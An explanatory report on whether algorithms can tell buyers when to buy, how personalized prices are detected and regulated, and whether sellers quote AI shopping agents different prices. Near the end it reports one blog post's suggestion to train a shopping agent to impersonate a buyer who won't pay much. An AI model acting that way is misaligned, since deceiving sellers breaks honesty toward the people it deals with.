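In 2003, Oren Etzioni, Craig Knoblock and their colleagues tested whether a program could tell travellers when to buy. They recorded over 12,000 fares in 41 days. Their software collected fares every three hours, according to USC Viterbi's *To buy, or not to buy?* (2003). University of Washington Magazine's *‘Hamlet’ could be the answer to air fare uncertainty* reports that some flights changed price up to seven times a day, and the round-trip fare for one flight from Los Angeles to Boston ranged from $275 to $2,524.

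The researchers' program, Hamlet, combined several data-mining methods to find patterns in these fares. They then simulated 4,488 passengers, each wanting a particular flight, and had Hamlet advise each one whether to buy or wait. They compared the savings from its advice with those of an imaginary buyer who knew every future fare.

| Result of the simulation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Passengers who could have saved by waiting | 341 of 4,488 |
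| Most that perfect foresight could have saved | $320,572 |
| What Hamlet saved | $198,074 |
| Hamlet's share of the possible savings | 61.8% |
| Hamlet's average saving for those 341 passengers | 23.8% |
| Hamlet's average saving for all passengers | 4.4% |

Capturing 61.8% of the possible savings was impressive for a pilot study, but the average passenger saved only 4.4% because most had nothing to gain by waiting. The 341 passengers who could gain by waiting were about 8% of the total, close to the 8% that Hortaçsu and colleagues found among real buyers two decades later. The two studies measured this differently, so the match may be partly luck.

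Hamlet's evaluation was also right for this problem because it measured the results of one rule over thousands of decisions. The imaginary buyer with perfect foresight was an upper limit that Hamlet wasn't expected to match on each ticket.

Etzioni turned the research into a company, Farecast, which opened its prediction site to the public in June 2006. In his announcement in *Farecast.com*, Etzioni (2006) claimed that simulations on more than 50 billion fare observations had shown the predictions to be accurate, but said the company wouldn't release the details. Microsoft bought Farecast for $115 million and built it into its search engine, Bing, in 2009 (Engadget, *Bing Travel's airfare price predictor is gone, but not forgotten*). By then, according to Microsoft (2009), the recommendations to "Buy Now" or "Wait" that travellers saw were based on 175 billion observations.

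By 2014 the feature was gone. Microsoft called this a business decision about where to focus its resources. Etzioni, quoted in PhocusWire's *Microsoft all but closes Bing Travel expands MSN Travel*, said Bing didn't want to pay Google for the data Farecast needed. Google had bought the supplier, ITA Software. In these accounts, neither Microsoft nor Etzioni said the predictions had failed or gave evidence that they worked.

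After Farecast ended, a journalist whose article MacSurfer linked to compared buying tickets two weeks before departure with buying them when the travel site Kayak recommended it, and judged the accuracy of fare prediction "pretty modest". This was one person's test, but it compared the tool's advice with a simple alternative, which the companies rarely do in their own claims.

The best-known claim comes from the travel app Hopper. Schneider (2019), writing for the company, put its "recommendation accuracy" at 95% up to a year in advance, and Going's *How to Use Hopper*, a guide from January 2026, still repeats the figure. But at the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, a tool that told every customer to buy immediately would have been right about 92% of the time. Hopper covers many more routes and much longer periods, so 92% isn't the exact baseline for it, but without a baseline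 nobody can tell how much skill the 95% represents. Hopper (2026) says in a press release that its predictions have saved travellers over $100 million, and gives no accuracy rate.

Google Flights labels a fare low, typical or high compared with past prices. On routes with enough data, it also shows when fares have usually been lowest, according to QuickOnlineTips' *How to Find Cheap Flights* (2026). On selected trips, Google describes its algorithms as "confident" that today's fare is the lowest it will be before departure, and pays the difference if the fare drops. This gives Google a good reason to be careful, but Google chooses which trips to cover, so even a perfect record on those wouldn't show how well it predicts fares on the rest.

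The Indian travel site Cleartrip launched a similar label in January 2026. It compares a fare only with prices from the last 30 days. *Book now or wait?* (Chadha, 2026) reports that a model to predict future fares is still in development. A $300 fare could rightly be labelled high because it was $250 last month, and still be the cheapest one left if it is about to rise to $380. Before faulting an agent for buying at a "high" fare, a user would also need to know which way fares on that route usually go next.

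### What has to match before two prices are compared

Two tickets for the same flight can differ in many ways, and so can two bookings for the same hotel room. A price comparison is fair only if the following details match.

| Detail | How a mismatch misleads |
|---|---|
| Fare brand | The cheaper ticket may be basic economy, without the seat choice or changes that the agent's ticket includes |
| Bags | A fare $40 lower is no saving for a traveller who then pays $45 for a suitcase |
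| Refundability | A refundable ticket or room costs more because the buyer can still change their mind |
| Connection | The cheaper trip may have a longer stop, or use two separate tickets that leave the traveller stranded if the first flight is late |
| Number of travellers | If only one seat is left at the low fare, a search for two people will usually show the higher fare for both |
| Room type | The same hotel may charge less for a smaller room, other beds or a stay without breakfast |
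| Taxes and charges | One site may leave out taxes, or a resort or booking fee, that another includes |
| Point of sale | The British and American versions of a site may offer different fares, in different currencies |

An airline's fare-class letter isn't enough to show that two fares match. In the Alaska Airlines example, the saver fare at $174.60 and the economy fare at $189.60 both belong to class L. Williams also found that the gap between basic and ordinary economy grew as departure approached, and that basic economy fares became harder to find. Confusing the two might therefore make it look as if the agent overpaid by $15 two months before the flight, and by much more in the last week.

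The time of the search has to match as well, and the user usually can't recreate it. An agent could solve most of this problem by saving the search results when it books, along with the time, the number of travellers and the conditions of each offer. The user could then check whether the results included a cheaper ticket with the same conditions. The saved results wouldn't include offers on sites the agent never searched, but they would settle many disputes that a search the next day can't.

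### Why a refundable hotel room is easier to judge

Hortaçsu and colleagues found that hotel companies such as InterContinental also divide work between pricing and revenue management departments. A price check works differently for hotels because many rates allow free cancellation until shortly before arrival. If the price falls, the user can book the room again at the lower rate and cancel the first reservation.

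The user can then book at the later price as well as use it as a benchmark. If an agent booked a refundable room for $300 and the same room later appears for $240 on the same terms, completing a second booking proves that the $60 saving was real. It also removes most doubts about whether the lower price was out of date, offered only to other buyers or missing a tax. The user should complete the new booking before cancelling the old one, and check the cancellation deadline in the hotel's time zone.

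The right to rebook changes the earlier calculation. With the same chances as for the flight, the user keeps the $300 room if the price rises and pays $240 if it falls:

0.6 × $300 + 0.4 × $240 = $276

This is $24 less on average than a $300 room that can't be cancelled. Refundable rates usually cost more, but in this example the user could pay up to $340 for the refundable room and still do no worse on average, because 0.6 × $340 + 0.4 × $240 is also $300. An agent that chose the refundable room at $320 would therefore have made the better choice, provided that someone kept checking the price, even though it might seem to have overpaid by $20.

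That last condition matters most when judging the agent. A fall in price after the booking doesn't show that the agent booked at the wrong time. But if the user had asked it to watch for lower prices, and the same room was available for $240 for a week before the cancellation deadline, the agent missed a $60 saving that required no prediction. Software can do this monitoring cheaply. MATR's *Can A.I. Get You Where You Want to Go for Less?* (2026), which points to a New York Times article from August, describes a wave of new services that use AI to monitor flight prices and hotel reservations.

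Travellers usually have much less time to rebook a flight than a hotel room. In the United States, a ticket bought from an airline at least seven days before departure comes with 24 hours of free cancellation or a free hold, according to QuickOnlineTips. An agent that searches again within those 24 hours can replace a $300 ticket with a $240 one. After that, a lower fare may be of no use to a traveller with a non-refundable ticket, and it shows only how that one fare happened to move.

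## How can a personalized price be detected when each buyer sees only one quote?

An agent that saves every price it sees while booking a trip has a record of only the prices that sellers quoted to its own user. The record doesn't include the price another buyer would have seen at the same moment.

### What a receipt leaves out

A quote depends on the item, the time and the buyer. A receipt shows only one combination of these, for example that this user was quoted $69 for a kettle at 9:14 p.m. To find out whether the shop charged this user more than others, someone has to know what it would have quoted another buyer for the same kettle at the same time.

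Suppose the user's sister looks up the same kettle at the same shop the next morning and sees $64. The $5 gap between the receipt and her quote has two parts:

price paid − later quote = (price paid − sister's price at 9:14) + (sister's price at 9:14 − later quote)

The first bracket is the price difference between the buyers, and the second is the overnight price change. Nobody knows the sister's price at 9:14, because she didn't ask for a quote then. Here are three possible values.

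| Sister's price at 9:14 p.m. | Difference between buyers | Overnight movement |
|---|---|---|
| $69 | $0 | $5 |
| $64 | $5 | $0 |
| $74 | −$5 | $10 |

In the first case, the shop cut its price overnight. In the second, it charged the user $5 more than it would have charged the sister. In the third, the user got a personal discount of $5, and the price then fell by $10 for the sister. The receipt and the later quote fit all three cases equally well, and checking the kettle's price again the next day won't show which one happened.

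It doesn't help if the user, rather than the sister, repeats the search, because the user is not quite the same buyer after the purchase. They no longer qualify for a new-customer discount, and the shop has a record that they paid $69 for a kettle.

### Matched accounts and a control

A checker can compare prices by requesting quotes at the same moment from accounts that differ in only one trait, such as the browser or purchase history. This rules out timing as the reason for a price difference, but leaves several other possible explanations.

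Prices can also differ for reasons unrelated to the buyer's traits, which Hannak, Soeller and colleagues call noise in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014). A shop may update a price between two requests, or a large site may answer from two data centres whose records don't quite match. The site may also be running an A/B test, which randomly assigns visitors to different versions of the site. To measure the noise, the researchers added a control account set up identically to one of the others. Any difference in price between those two accounts can't be due to their traits.

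In an invented example, a tester wants to know whether a hotel site charges more to people who have booked expensive rooms before. Account A has a history of such bookings, account B has no history, and account C is an exact copy of B. All three request the same 400 room prices at the same moments.

| Comparison | Prices that differ | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A with B (different histories) | 32 of 400 | 8% |
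| B with C (identical accounts) | 24 of 400 | 6% |
| Left after subtracting the noise | 8 of 400 | 2 percentage points |

Without account C, the tester would report that booking history changes 8% of prices instead of 2%. Even with account C, the tester can't tell the eight prices that the history changed from the other 24. The method estimates a rate for the whole site, so it can't prove that any particular quote was personalized.

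Even the remaining 2-point difference could be due to chance. With 400 prices, its margin of error is about 3.6 points either way, if the prices vary independently. The tester would need roughly 1,300 prices for a 2-point difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

One control account isn't always enough. When Hannak and colleagues tested the travel site Expedia, their control account never got the same results as the identical account it was paired with, but it matched unrelated test accounts day after day. Expedia was sorting visitors into at least three groups by their cookies, the small files a site stores in a browser, and showing each group different hotels. An account that deleted its cookies after every search landed in the three groups 62%, 21% and 9% of the time.

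With those shares, there is about a one-in-five chance that two identical control accounts fall into the same group while the test account falls into another. The controls would then agree, and the random assignment would look like an effect of the test account's history. Using many accounts for each trait solves this, because random assignments even out.

That is a lot of work for a small purchase such as a kettle. An agent could run a simpler test by requesting the same price from two signed-out sessions at the moment of purchase and saving both quotes alongside its own. This assumes that the shop treats the agent's sessions like those of any other visitor. Larger tests are also getting easier to run. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that operate test accounts and vary a user's attributes separately from their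 behaviour, though it covers personalized content in general rather than prices.

### What the audits found

Researchers have looked for personalized prices since at least 2012, and the trait that has most often mattered is location.

In July of that year, Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues, in *Detecting price and search discrimination on the Internet*, checked 600 products at 200 online shops, changing one thing at a time. Browsers and operating systems didn't affect prices. Location didn't affect the price of most products, but the prices of some Kindle e-books differed by up to 166% between countries. Prices at the office-supplies chain Staples differed by up to 3.9% within Massachusetts. The researchers didn't claim that these gaps reflected what customers were willing to pay, since the cost of digital rights or local competition could also explain them.

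They followed this with $heriff, a browser extension that let a shopper highlight a price and then fetched the same page from 14 places around the world. *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues, 2013) reports that 340 users in 18 countries made 1,500 such checks. The team then collected prices daily for a week from 21 retailers where the checks had revealed differences. At most of these retailers, the gap between the highest and lowest price was 10% to 30%. The figures don't describe online shops in general, because the team chose retailers whose prices varied.

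Both studies also tested personal profiles. In 2012 the researchers trained one browser for a week on luxury sites and another on discount sites, then requested the same products with each. The two profiles got the same prices, as did the same kind of profiles in the 2013 study. But the profiles sometimes led to different products. The headphones Google suggested to the "affluent" browser cost four times as much on average as those it suggested to the thrifty one. A price check on the headphones wouldn't reveal that the suggestions differed.

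The prices of some products also depended on how the shopper reached the shop's site. Visitors who came through a discount site saw prices 23% lower than those who went to the shop directly. An agent that goes straight to the shop could miss such a discount, and the loss would count against the agent's search because the discount was available to this user.

Staples' online prices show how easily a location effect can be mistaken for a more personal one. The Wall Street Journal tested the chain's website and found that distance to a rival's store explained about 90% of the price pattern, according to the Tow Center's *Price Discrimination in Online Commerce*. Geoghegan and colleagues describe the result as higher prices in low-income neighbourhoods, which had fewer competing stores. Both descriptions can be true, because a tester who compared rich and poor customers would have found a gap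 even if Staples had set prices using only its competitors' locations.

Hannak and colleagues covered more traits. They recruited 300 people through an online job marketplace and had them run searches on ten retail sites and six travel sites. Each time a participant searched, the researchers' server ran the same search from two clean browsers at the same moment, and the differences between those two results measured the noise. On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices. A few sites, especially travel sites, had more, and some of their price gaps reached hundreds of dollars. One participant got a price of $633 for a hotel when both clean browsers got $565.

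The researchers couldn't tell which of these participants' traits changed the price, because real people differ in too many ways. So they created their own accounts and varied one trait at a time. Most of these experiments showed no effect on prices, but three traits did affect them.

| Site | Trait | Prices affected | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets | Signed in to an account | About 5% of hotels | $12 cheaper |
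| Travelocity | Browsing on an Apple mobile device | About 5% of hotels | $15 cheaper |
| Home Depot | Browsing on an Android phone | About 6% of products | $0.41 dearer |

Cheaptickets marked its lower prices as members-only, while Travelocity gave no sign that its prices were different. The researchers also spent a week building histories of cheap and expensive bookings on several travel sites, and found no site that changed its prices in response.

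Geoghegan and colleagues say this study detected surveillance pricing on nine of 16 sites. That overstates the finding, because the nine include sites that showed people different products or a different order of results at the same prices. However, the other seven sites may still personalize prices, since the study could only detect effects of the traits it tested.

The most direct attempt to tell whether price differences come from personal data or chance is *Who is fiddling with prices?* (Iordanou, Soriente and colleagues, 2017). The researchers built a system that sent price requests through other users' browsers without leaving a trace in those users' histories. About 1,000 people used it for several months. It found retailers that quoted different prices to different people within the same country, and the researchers concluded that the cause was A/B testing rather than personal data.

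### The Instacart test

The most prominent recent test examined Instacart, an American service for ordering from supermarkets for delivery or collection. In September 2025, volunteers on video calls filled their carts with the same 18 to 20 items from the same store at the same time, then sent in screenshots. Of 437 participants, 193 supplied data complete enough to use. Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, ran the test with Consumer Reports and the journalism organization More Perfect Union, and reported the results in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025).

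About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Whole baskets varied by about 7%. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, and only 8% of participants saw the lowest total. Timing and delivery can't explain these differences, because everyone shopped at the same time and the researchers designed the tests to exclude delivery charges from the prices. The results were no different in a session where participants sat in the same room.

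Crackers from the Seattle store show how much a single second quote can miss.

| Price of the same crackers | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| $3.99 | 8% |
| $4.31 | 8% |
| $4.69 | 22% |
| $4.89 | 62% |

If an agent paid $4.89 and the user asked one friend to check the price at the same moment, there was a 62% chance that the friend would also see $4.89. With three friends, there was a 24% chance that all of them would. The user would then conclude that everyone paid the same, although more than a third of shoppers were getting a lower price.

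The test showed that different people saw different prices at the same time, but not that personal profiles caused the differences. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart where they had that information, and found no meaningful link with any of them. Instacart told them that it assigned customers to price tests at random and used no personal or demographic data, but that consumer-goods brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts.

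Random assignment fits the results fairly well. At each store, participants fell into a few groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. Hannak and colleagues had found similar groups on Expedia, where assignment was random. But a company that sorted customers by their data could produce such groups too, and Instacart advertised to retailers that it could target offers by shopping habits and by distance to a competing store. With 193 participants spread over five stores, the test could easily have missed a small effect, and it didn't collect browsing histories or use identical control accounts. Instacart's explanation seems likelier, but only a test with controls could have settled it.

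Groundwork's best-known figure, an extra cost of about $1,200 a year for a family of four, needs more caution. It is 7% of the $17,424 a year that Instacart estimates such a family spends on groceries. A family would pay that much more than another only if it got the most expensive basket every week and the other always got the cheapest. If Instacart regularly moved shoppers between price groups, most families would pay close to the average over a year. Groundwork observed each shopper only once, so its test can't show how long anyone stayed in a group.

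Instacart announced on 22 December 2025 that it was ending the price tests, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, had already opened an investigation, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025).

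Whether a price came from a random test or a profile makes little difference to someone checking an agent's purchase. A user whose account got the crackers at $4.89 couldn't have bought them at $3.99 through that account, so the extra 90 cents comes from price differences between buyers and doesn't count against the agent's search. The cause matters more for future purchases, because a random assignment may favour the user next time, but a profile that marks them as willing to pay more will probably keep costing them money.

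### How common is it?

The FTC used its legal powers to demand documents from companies that sell pricing tools, and its staff published initial findings in January 2025. According to Groundwork, the staff found that the vendors had 250 client companies and that such firms could use detailed data about individuals to set different prices. Groundwork adds that the Trump administration later shelved the inquiry. The findings don't show how often the clients set prices this way.

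Sellers could almost certainly make personalized pricing work. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites research by Shiller (2020), which found that browsing histories alone are highly effective for estimating the most a person would pay. The paper adds that an agent's behaviour could give sellers another clue.

Actual cases are harder to confirm. Delta Air Lines said it aimed to have AI set 20% of its prices by the end of 2025. After an outcry from legislators and customers, it denied that it would use AI to set individual prices. Geoghegan and colleagues point out that the denial didn't rule out sorting passengers into groups by what they would pay. That is a fair reading, but an airline can also use AI for ordinary revenue management, which needs no personal data.

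The JetBlue case is weaker. When a customer complained about a higher fare, customer service suggested clearing the browser history or using a private window. The reply spread widely as proof that the airline tracked its customers, but that is disputed, and the support agent may have been repeating common travel advice. A fare can also rise between two searches because somebody bought the last cheap seat. Hannak and colleagues cite an earlier study that looked for price discrimination on the websites of 25 major airlines and found none.

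A traveller can test the theory that private windows show lower fares with a small version of the control method, by searching for the same flight at the same time in one ordinary window and two private ones. If the two private windows show different fares, the site's prices vary even between matching searches, and the comparison means little. If they show the same fare and the ordinary window repeatedly shows a higher one, the theory starts to look plausible. This test can't detect pricing based on location or device, because those are the same for all three windows.

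Ride-hailing is a stronger case than either airline. Geoghegan and colleagues cite a Consumer Reports study in which dozens of people requested the same trip from Uber or Lyft within seconds of each other and saw different base prices. The companies attribute such differences to market conditions, which can change within seconds as drivers accept other trips. That explanation is less convincing when the requests are milliseconds apart.

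The analyst Neil Saunders may well be right that personalized pricing isn't widespread in mainstream retail. In *Science of price experimentation at Amazon*, scientists at Amazon, the largest online shop that agents deal with, write that the company does not show different customers different prices at the same time. It therefore tests prices by changing a product's price for everyone and comparing the results with those for other products. If that is accurate, a price-history chart is a much better benchmark for an Amazon purchase than for groceries from Instacart. But this is Amazon's own claim, and Mikians and colleagues saw Kindle prices vary between accounts in 2013 and could not explain why.

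Together, the studies provide good evidence that prices differ because of location, membership and random tests. There is much less evidence that shops raise a price because of one person's profile, partly because such increases are the hardest price differences to detect. A user who finds an unexplained extra $5 on a receipt should probably suspect the more ordinary causes first.

### What the law would tell a buyer

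A seller knows which data it used to set a price, so a law requiring it to disclose that data could replace much of the work of detecting personalized prices. American states and cities have started to pass such laws, but buyers would learn very little from the disclosures required by most of those passed so far.

Since 10 November 2025, New York State has required businesses to label prices set by an algorithm using a customer's personal data. The label must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", according to the National Law Review. A user who sees this label beside a $69 kettle learns that another buyer might have seen a different price. Groundwork objects that the label doesn't specify which data the company used, or whether they made the price higher or lower.

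The label requirement made the Washington Post disclose that it used readers' data to set subscription prices, and the newspaper now faces a class action, according to Geoghegan and colleagues. But companies may also display the label when the data are fairly innocuous. Uber shows it to New Yorkers but insists that it uses only location and demand, according to Liberal.gr's *Νέος νόμος στη Νέα Υόρκη για την γνωστοποίηση της εξατομικευμένης τιμολόγησης*, which cites the New York Times. The rule excludes some location data used only to calculate transport fares, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Requirements*, so Uber may be labelling more than it has to.

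Connecticut's notice will be more useful because buyers will learn from it that their price was raised, though not by how much. From 1 July 2027, the state will generally prohibit retailers and delivery services from using surveillance pricing. Other businesses that use it online will have to state "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", or something very similar.

Maryland's law, which took effect on 1 October 2026, bars large food shops and food delivery services from using personal data to charge an individual more for food that is exempt from the state's sales tax. Legislators removed wording that would have extended this rule to groups of consumers. Buyers can't sue under the law, and it doesn't require a general notice, so it gives shoppers no new information for checking a price. New Jersey has also passed restrictions on prices based on personal data.

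FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in October that the agency lacks the authority to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances. *FTC warns retailers about AI-powered personalized pricing* (Broderick, 2026) reports his warning that businesses may still be breaking the law if they don't tell customers how they use personal data to set a price. Marketplace reports that the FTC is also investigating the pricing of several large airlines, ride-hailing companies and retailers, including Walmart. The agency could demand the internal records that outside researchers lack, but it hasn't announced any findings.

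Most of these laws leave room for discounts and loyalty schemes, which can produce the same prices as a surcharge. Suppose one shop sells a kettle for $64 and uses personal data to add $5 for customers who seem willing to pay it. Another lists the kettle at $69 and sends a $5 coupon to customers who might otherwise leave. In both shops, some people pay $64 and others pay $69. Legislators set out to stop the first practice, but many of the exemptions would allow some version of the second. Connecticut, for instance, generally won't require its notice on a discounted price. A missing notice is therefore weak evidence that everyone paid the same price.

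Buyers can lose discounts by being loyal to a shop. Geoghegan and colleagues describe a Washington Post writer who found that the more he bought at Starbucks, the fewer discounts he got. If an agent always orders from the same shop through the same account, the user might lose discounts in the same way, and each receipt would still show the normal price.

New York City's bill has stricter conditions for discounts. The council passed it on 12 November 2026 by 44 votes to 5, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. As of 24 November, Mayor Zohran Mamdani had not signed it but had indicated he would. It becomes law after 30 days unless he vetoes it, and takes effect a year later. A similar state bill is before Governor Kathy Hochul.

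The city bill would ban surveillance pricing but allow discounts for members, for groups such as veterans, and for a customer's past purchases. Fox Rothschild's *NYC Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) explains that a shop basing a discount on past purchases would have to disclose this, and couldn't combine the purchase records with any other personal data except loyalty programme membership. So a coupon for someone who bought coffee there last month could be legal, but not one that also depended on the websites they had visited.

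The most useful part of New York City's personalized pricing law for a price check is that businesses offering personalized discounts would have to tell customers, on request, which personal data they considered in setting a particular price, and how (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law*, 2026). A user could then send a shop the receipt for the $69 kettle and learn, for example, that their purchase history had disqualified them from a coupon. If the shop also gave the coupon's value, the user could correct the benchmark without finding anyone else who had searched at 9:14 p.m.

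## Do sellers quote AI agents different prices?

A shop can tell a customer only about the pricing data it had. When an agent makes the purchase, that data may include the fact that the buyer is software and details about the user that the agent passed on. Sellers could therefore quote agents different prices, and some discounts already appear only inside one company's assistant. Whether any shop charges more or less because the buyer is software is still unknown.

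### Three reasons for a different quote

Suppose a shop's website sells a kettle to ordinary visitors for $80. An agent could get another price for three separate reasons.

| Reason | Invented example | What the seller responds to |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer is software | Every AI agent gets the kettle for $76, whoever its user is | The agent's identity |
| The agent passes on the user's data | The agent says that its user belongs to the shop's loyalty programme, and the price drops to $72 | Facts about the user |
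| The offer exists only inside one assistant | Someone chatting with Google's AI search sees the kettle for $64, a deal the shop's own site doesn't show | The conversation, and the assistant hosting it |

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for messages between agents and shops, shows how each could happen. Google launched it in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. The project's website now also lists Amazon, Microsoft and Meta among its developers.

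The protocol's specification, UCP (2026), requires every request from an agent to include the web address of a public profile of the company that runs the agent. The shop must fetch and check that profile unless it already has a copy. The purpose is to establish which functions both sides support, such as discount codes, and the rule doesn't cover prices. But the shop learns which company runs the agent before it quotes a price, so it could easily program a 5% discount or surcharge for that company's agents. An agent that clicks through an ordinary website doesn't have to identify itself this way, so the shop would need another way to recognize it.

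An agent can also tell the shop a lot about its user. UCP's *Catalog Capability* has fields for the buyer's postcode and intent, and gives "looking for a gift under $50" as an example of intent. The agent can claim benefits for the user, such as a loyalty membership or a store card, and the shop may adjust its prices in response. UCP's *Catalog Search Capability* advises agents to keep such details non-identifying and to start with coarse ones. That advice matters less once the user links their shop account to the agent, because the shop then knows who is buying.

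Companies that use the protocol treat this information differently. Shopify offers personalized search results, though not personalized prices, to agents whose users have signed in to its Shop service. Amazon tells sellers who connect to its Alexa+ assistant never to derive prices from the values in Alexa's requests. Taken literally, this forbids sellers from basing prices on what the agent tells them about the user, but Amazon may only want to stop them from trusting an outdated figure in a request.

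### What an agent gives away by shopping

An agent may reveal what its user would pay even if it sends none of these details. *When Agents Shop for You* tested this in 720 simulated conversations about wireless headphones. In half of them, the researchers described the user to the buyer's agent, for example as a consultant who travels often and wants strong noise cancellation. In the other half, they gave the agent a maximum budget and told it to keep the figure secret. Another AI model then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

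With the descriptions, the estimate rose by $1.00 for each extra dollar that the researchers had assigned to the user. With the secret budgets, it rose by only 21 cents. When the researchers removed every mention of the user's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations, the estimate still rose by 93 cents, because the way the agent shopped revealed what kind of user it was buying for. For example, an agent buying for a student will deliberate over a $40 price difference that a well-paid consultant's agent ignores.

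The estimates based on descriptions were still wrong by $48 on average, which is almost the entire budget of a $50 buyer. The researchers had also invented the buyers and assigned their budgets, and the budget of a real consultant who hates spending money would be harder to estimate. No seller in the experiment used the estimates to set a price. Still, a user who worries about this might do better to give the agent a spending limit instead of personal details, though the agent would then choose somewhat less well. *Privacy and prices* (2026), a blog post, goes further and suggests training the agent to impersonate someone who won't pay much.

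### The dispute over Direct Offers

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced UCP on 11 January 2026. Lindsay Owens runs Groundwork Collaborative, the think tank behind the Instacart test. She wrote on X the same day that Google planned to use people's chat data to overcharge them, and she pointed to the phrase "personalized upselling" in Google's plans. PPC Land's *Google's shopping AI sparks surveillance pricing debate* reports her argument that combining search history, AI conversations and retailers' data could create "the ultimate surveillance pricing squeeze".

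Google replied two days later that her claims about pricing were inaccurate. It said it prohibits merchants from showing higher prices on Google than on their own sites, and that "upselling" means showing people premium products, which they are free to ignore. Owens had also criticized Direct Offers, a new advertising format that lets merchants lower a price or add something like free shipping. Google said the format "cannot be used to raise prices". According to Storyboard18, Google also told TechCrunch that its Business Agent, a chatbot that answers shoppers on a retailer's behalf, can't change the retailer's prices based on an individual's data.

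Google's account of what it had launched is better supported. Owens relied on a roadmap and technical documents, and she didn't identify a shopper who had paid more. But Google's price ceiling is a rule for merchants, as PPC Land points out, and nothing in the technology enforces it. UCP can transmit high prices as well as low ones, so another company's assistant would need a similar rule. The ceiling is also hard to apply to a shop whose website shows different prices to different visitors, because there is no single site price to compare with.

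Google also didn't say in its reply what data it uses to decide who gets an offer or how it would explain that decision to users, as Swant (2026) noted in *Big Tech’s AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for ‘Surveillance Pricing’ Laws*. Megan Gray, a former Federal Trade Commission attorney, thought the alarm was overblown. She told Swant, "Upselling is not the same thing as surveillance pricing."

In Google's material for advertisers, *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed*, Srinivasan (2026) writes that retailers enter the discounts they are willing to give and Google's AI decides when to show one. Her example is a shopper who asks for a stylish, easy-to-clean rug for a busy dining room and sees a special discount next to the product. Ginny Marvin, who represents Google Ads to advertisers, wrote that retailers no longer need to "guess who needs a discount", because the AI will judge from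 "shopper intent and market context". She added that the format is meant to produce "incremental conversions", or sales that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Direct Offers Ads & Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026) quotes her posts.

Marvin also promised that the AI would never invent a deal. Retailers still supply the promotions, but in May, Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced that Gemini would soon combine a retailer's promotions into a deal for one specific search. Google's *Direct Offers*, a page for advertisers, says that hotels will also be able to show exclusive rates while someone plans a trip with the assistant. A user who later looked up the same room on the hotel's website might find only a higher price.

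### How a discount for some can cost others more

Google's ceiling compares two prices for the same item from the same shop. It doesn't limit the shop's regular price, which the shop may well set higher once it can aim discounts at people who would otherwise leave.

Suppose the kettle costs the shop $40. Of 100 interested shoppers, 50 would pay up to $80 and the other 50 up to $64.

| What the shop charges | Kettles sold | Profit |
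|---|---|---|
| $64 for everyone | 100 | 100 × $24 = $2,400 |
| $80 for everyone | 50 | 50 × $40 = $2,000 |
| $80, with 20% off for the 50 who would otherwise leave | 100 | 50 × $40 + 50 × $24 = $3,200 |

If the shop has to charge everyone the same price, it does best at $64. Once it can choose who sees a discount, it does best by raising the regular price to $80. Half of the shoppers then still pay $64, and the other half pay $16 more. The shop has kept to Google's rule, since nobody saw a higher price on Google than on the shop's own site.

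The result depends on the mix of shoppers. If 70 of the 100 would pay $80, the shop would charge everyone $80 without selective discounts, because 70 × $40 is $2,800. The discount then lets 30 more people buy a kettle, and nobody pays more. Owens's worry fits the first case and Google's description fits the second, but an outsider can't tell which case a particular shop is in without knowing what it would have charged without the discounts.

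*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra (2023), who estimated that personalized prices would raise a firm's profit by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but customers as a group would lose 23% of their consumer surplus, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. The experiment didn't involve AI agents or Direct Offers.

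Offers like these also distort a price check. An agent that bought the kettle through Google for $64 seems to have saved $16 over the shop's website price, but everyone might have paid $64 if the shop couldn't target its discounts. Another company's agent that paid $80 seems to have wasted $16, even though it couldn't get the offer and its user might not have seen it on Google either.

### Has anyone measured an agent-only price?

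Neither Owens's criticism nor Google's replies include a measured case of a shop quoting one price to software and another to a person. Some blogs name retailers that supposedly give agents a discount, but they cite no source, and such claims are very weak evidence unless the retailer confirms them. *Privacy and prices* quotes Jackie Snow, who wrote in the Wall Street Journal in June that even for human shoppers it was "difficult to find more than isolated cases" of personalized pricing.

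An agent-only price could be higher or lower than the price shown to people. A shop might charge agents less because they can compare dozens of shops in seconds, or more if it noticed that one company's agents rarely look anywhere else. To find out, a tester could request the same products at the same moment through UCP and from two signed-out browsers, with the second browser as a control.

### When the seller has an agent too

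Xie's paper, a theoretical one from July 2026, considers sales in which software sets the price as well as doing the buying. The seller tells its pricing agent what share of the item's value to leave to the buyer. The buyer tells their own agent what share to insist on. Each agent then estimates the item's value to the buyer from its own data, and neither side can change its instructions afterwards. A sale needs

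(1 − seller's promised share) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − buyer's required share) × buyer's estimate

The left side is the price the seller's agent asks, and the right side is the most the buyer's agent will accept.

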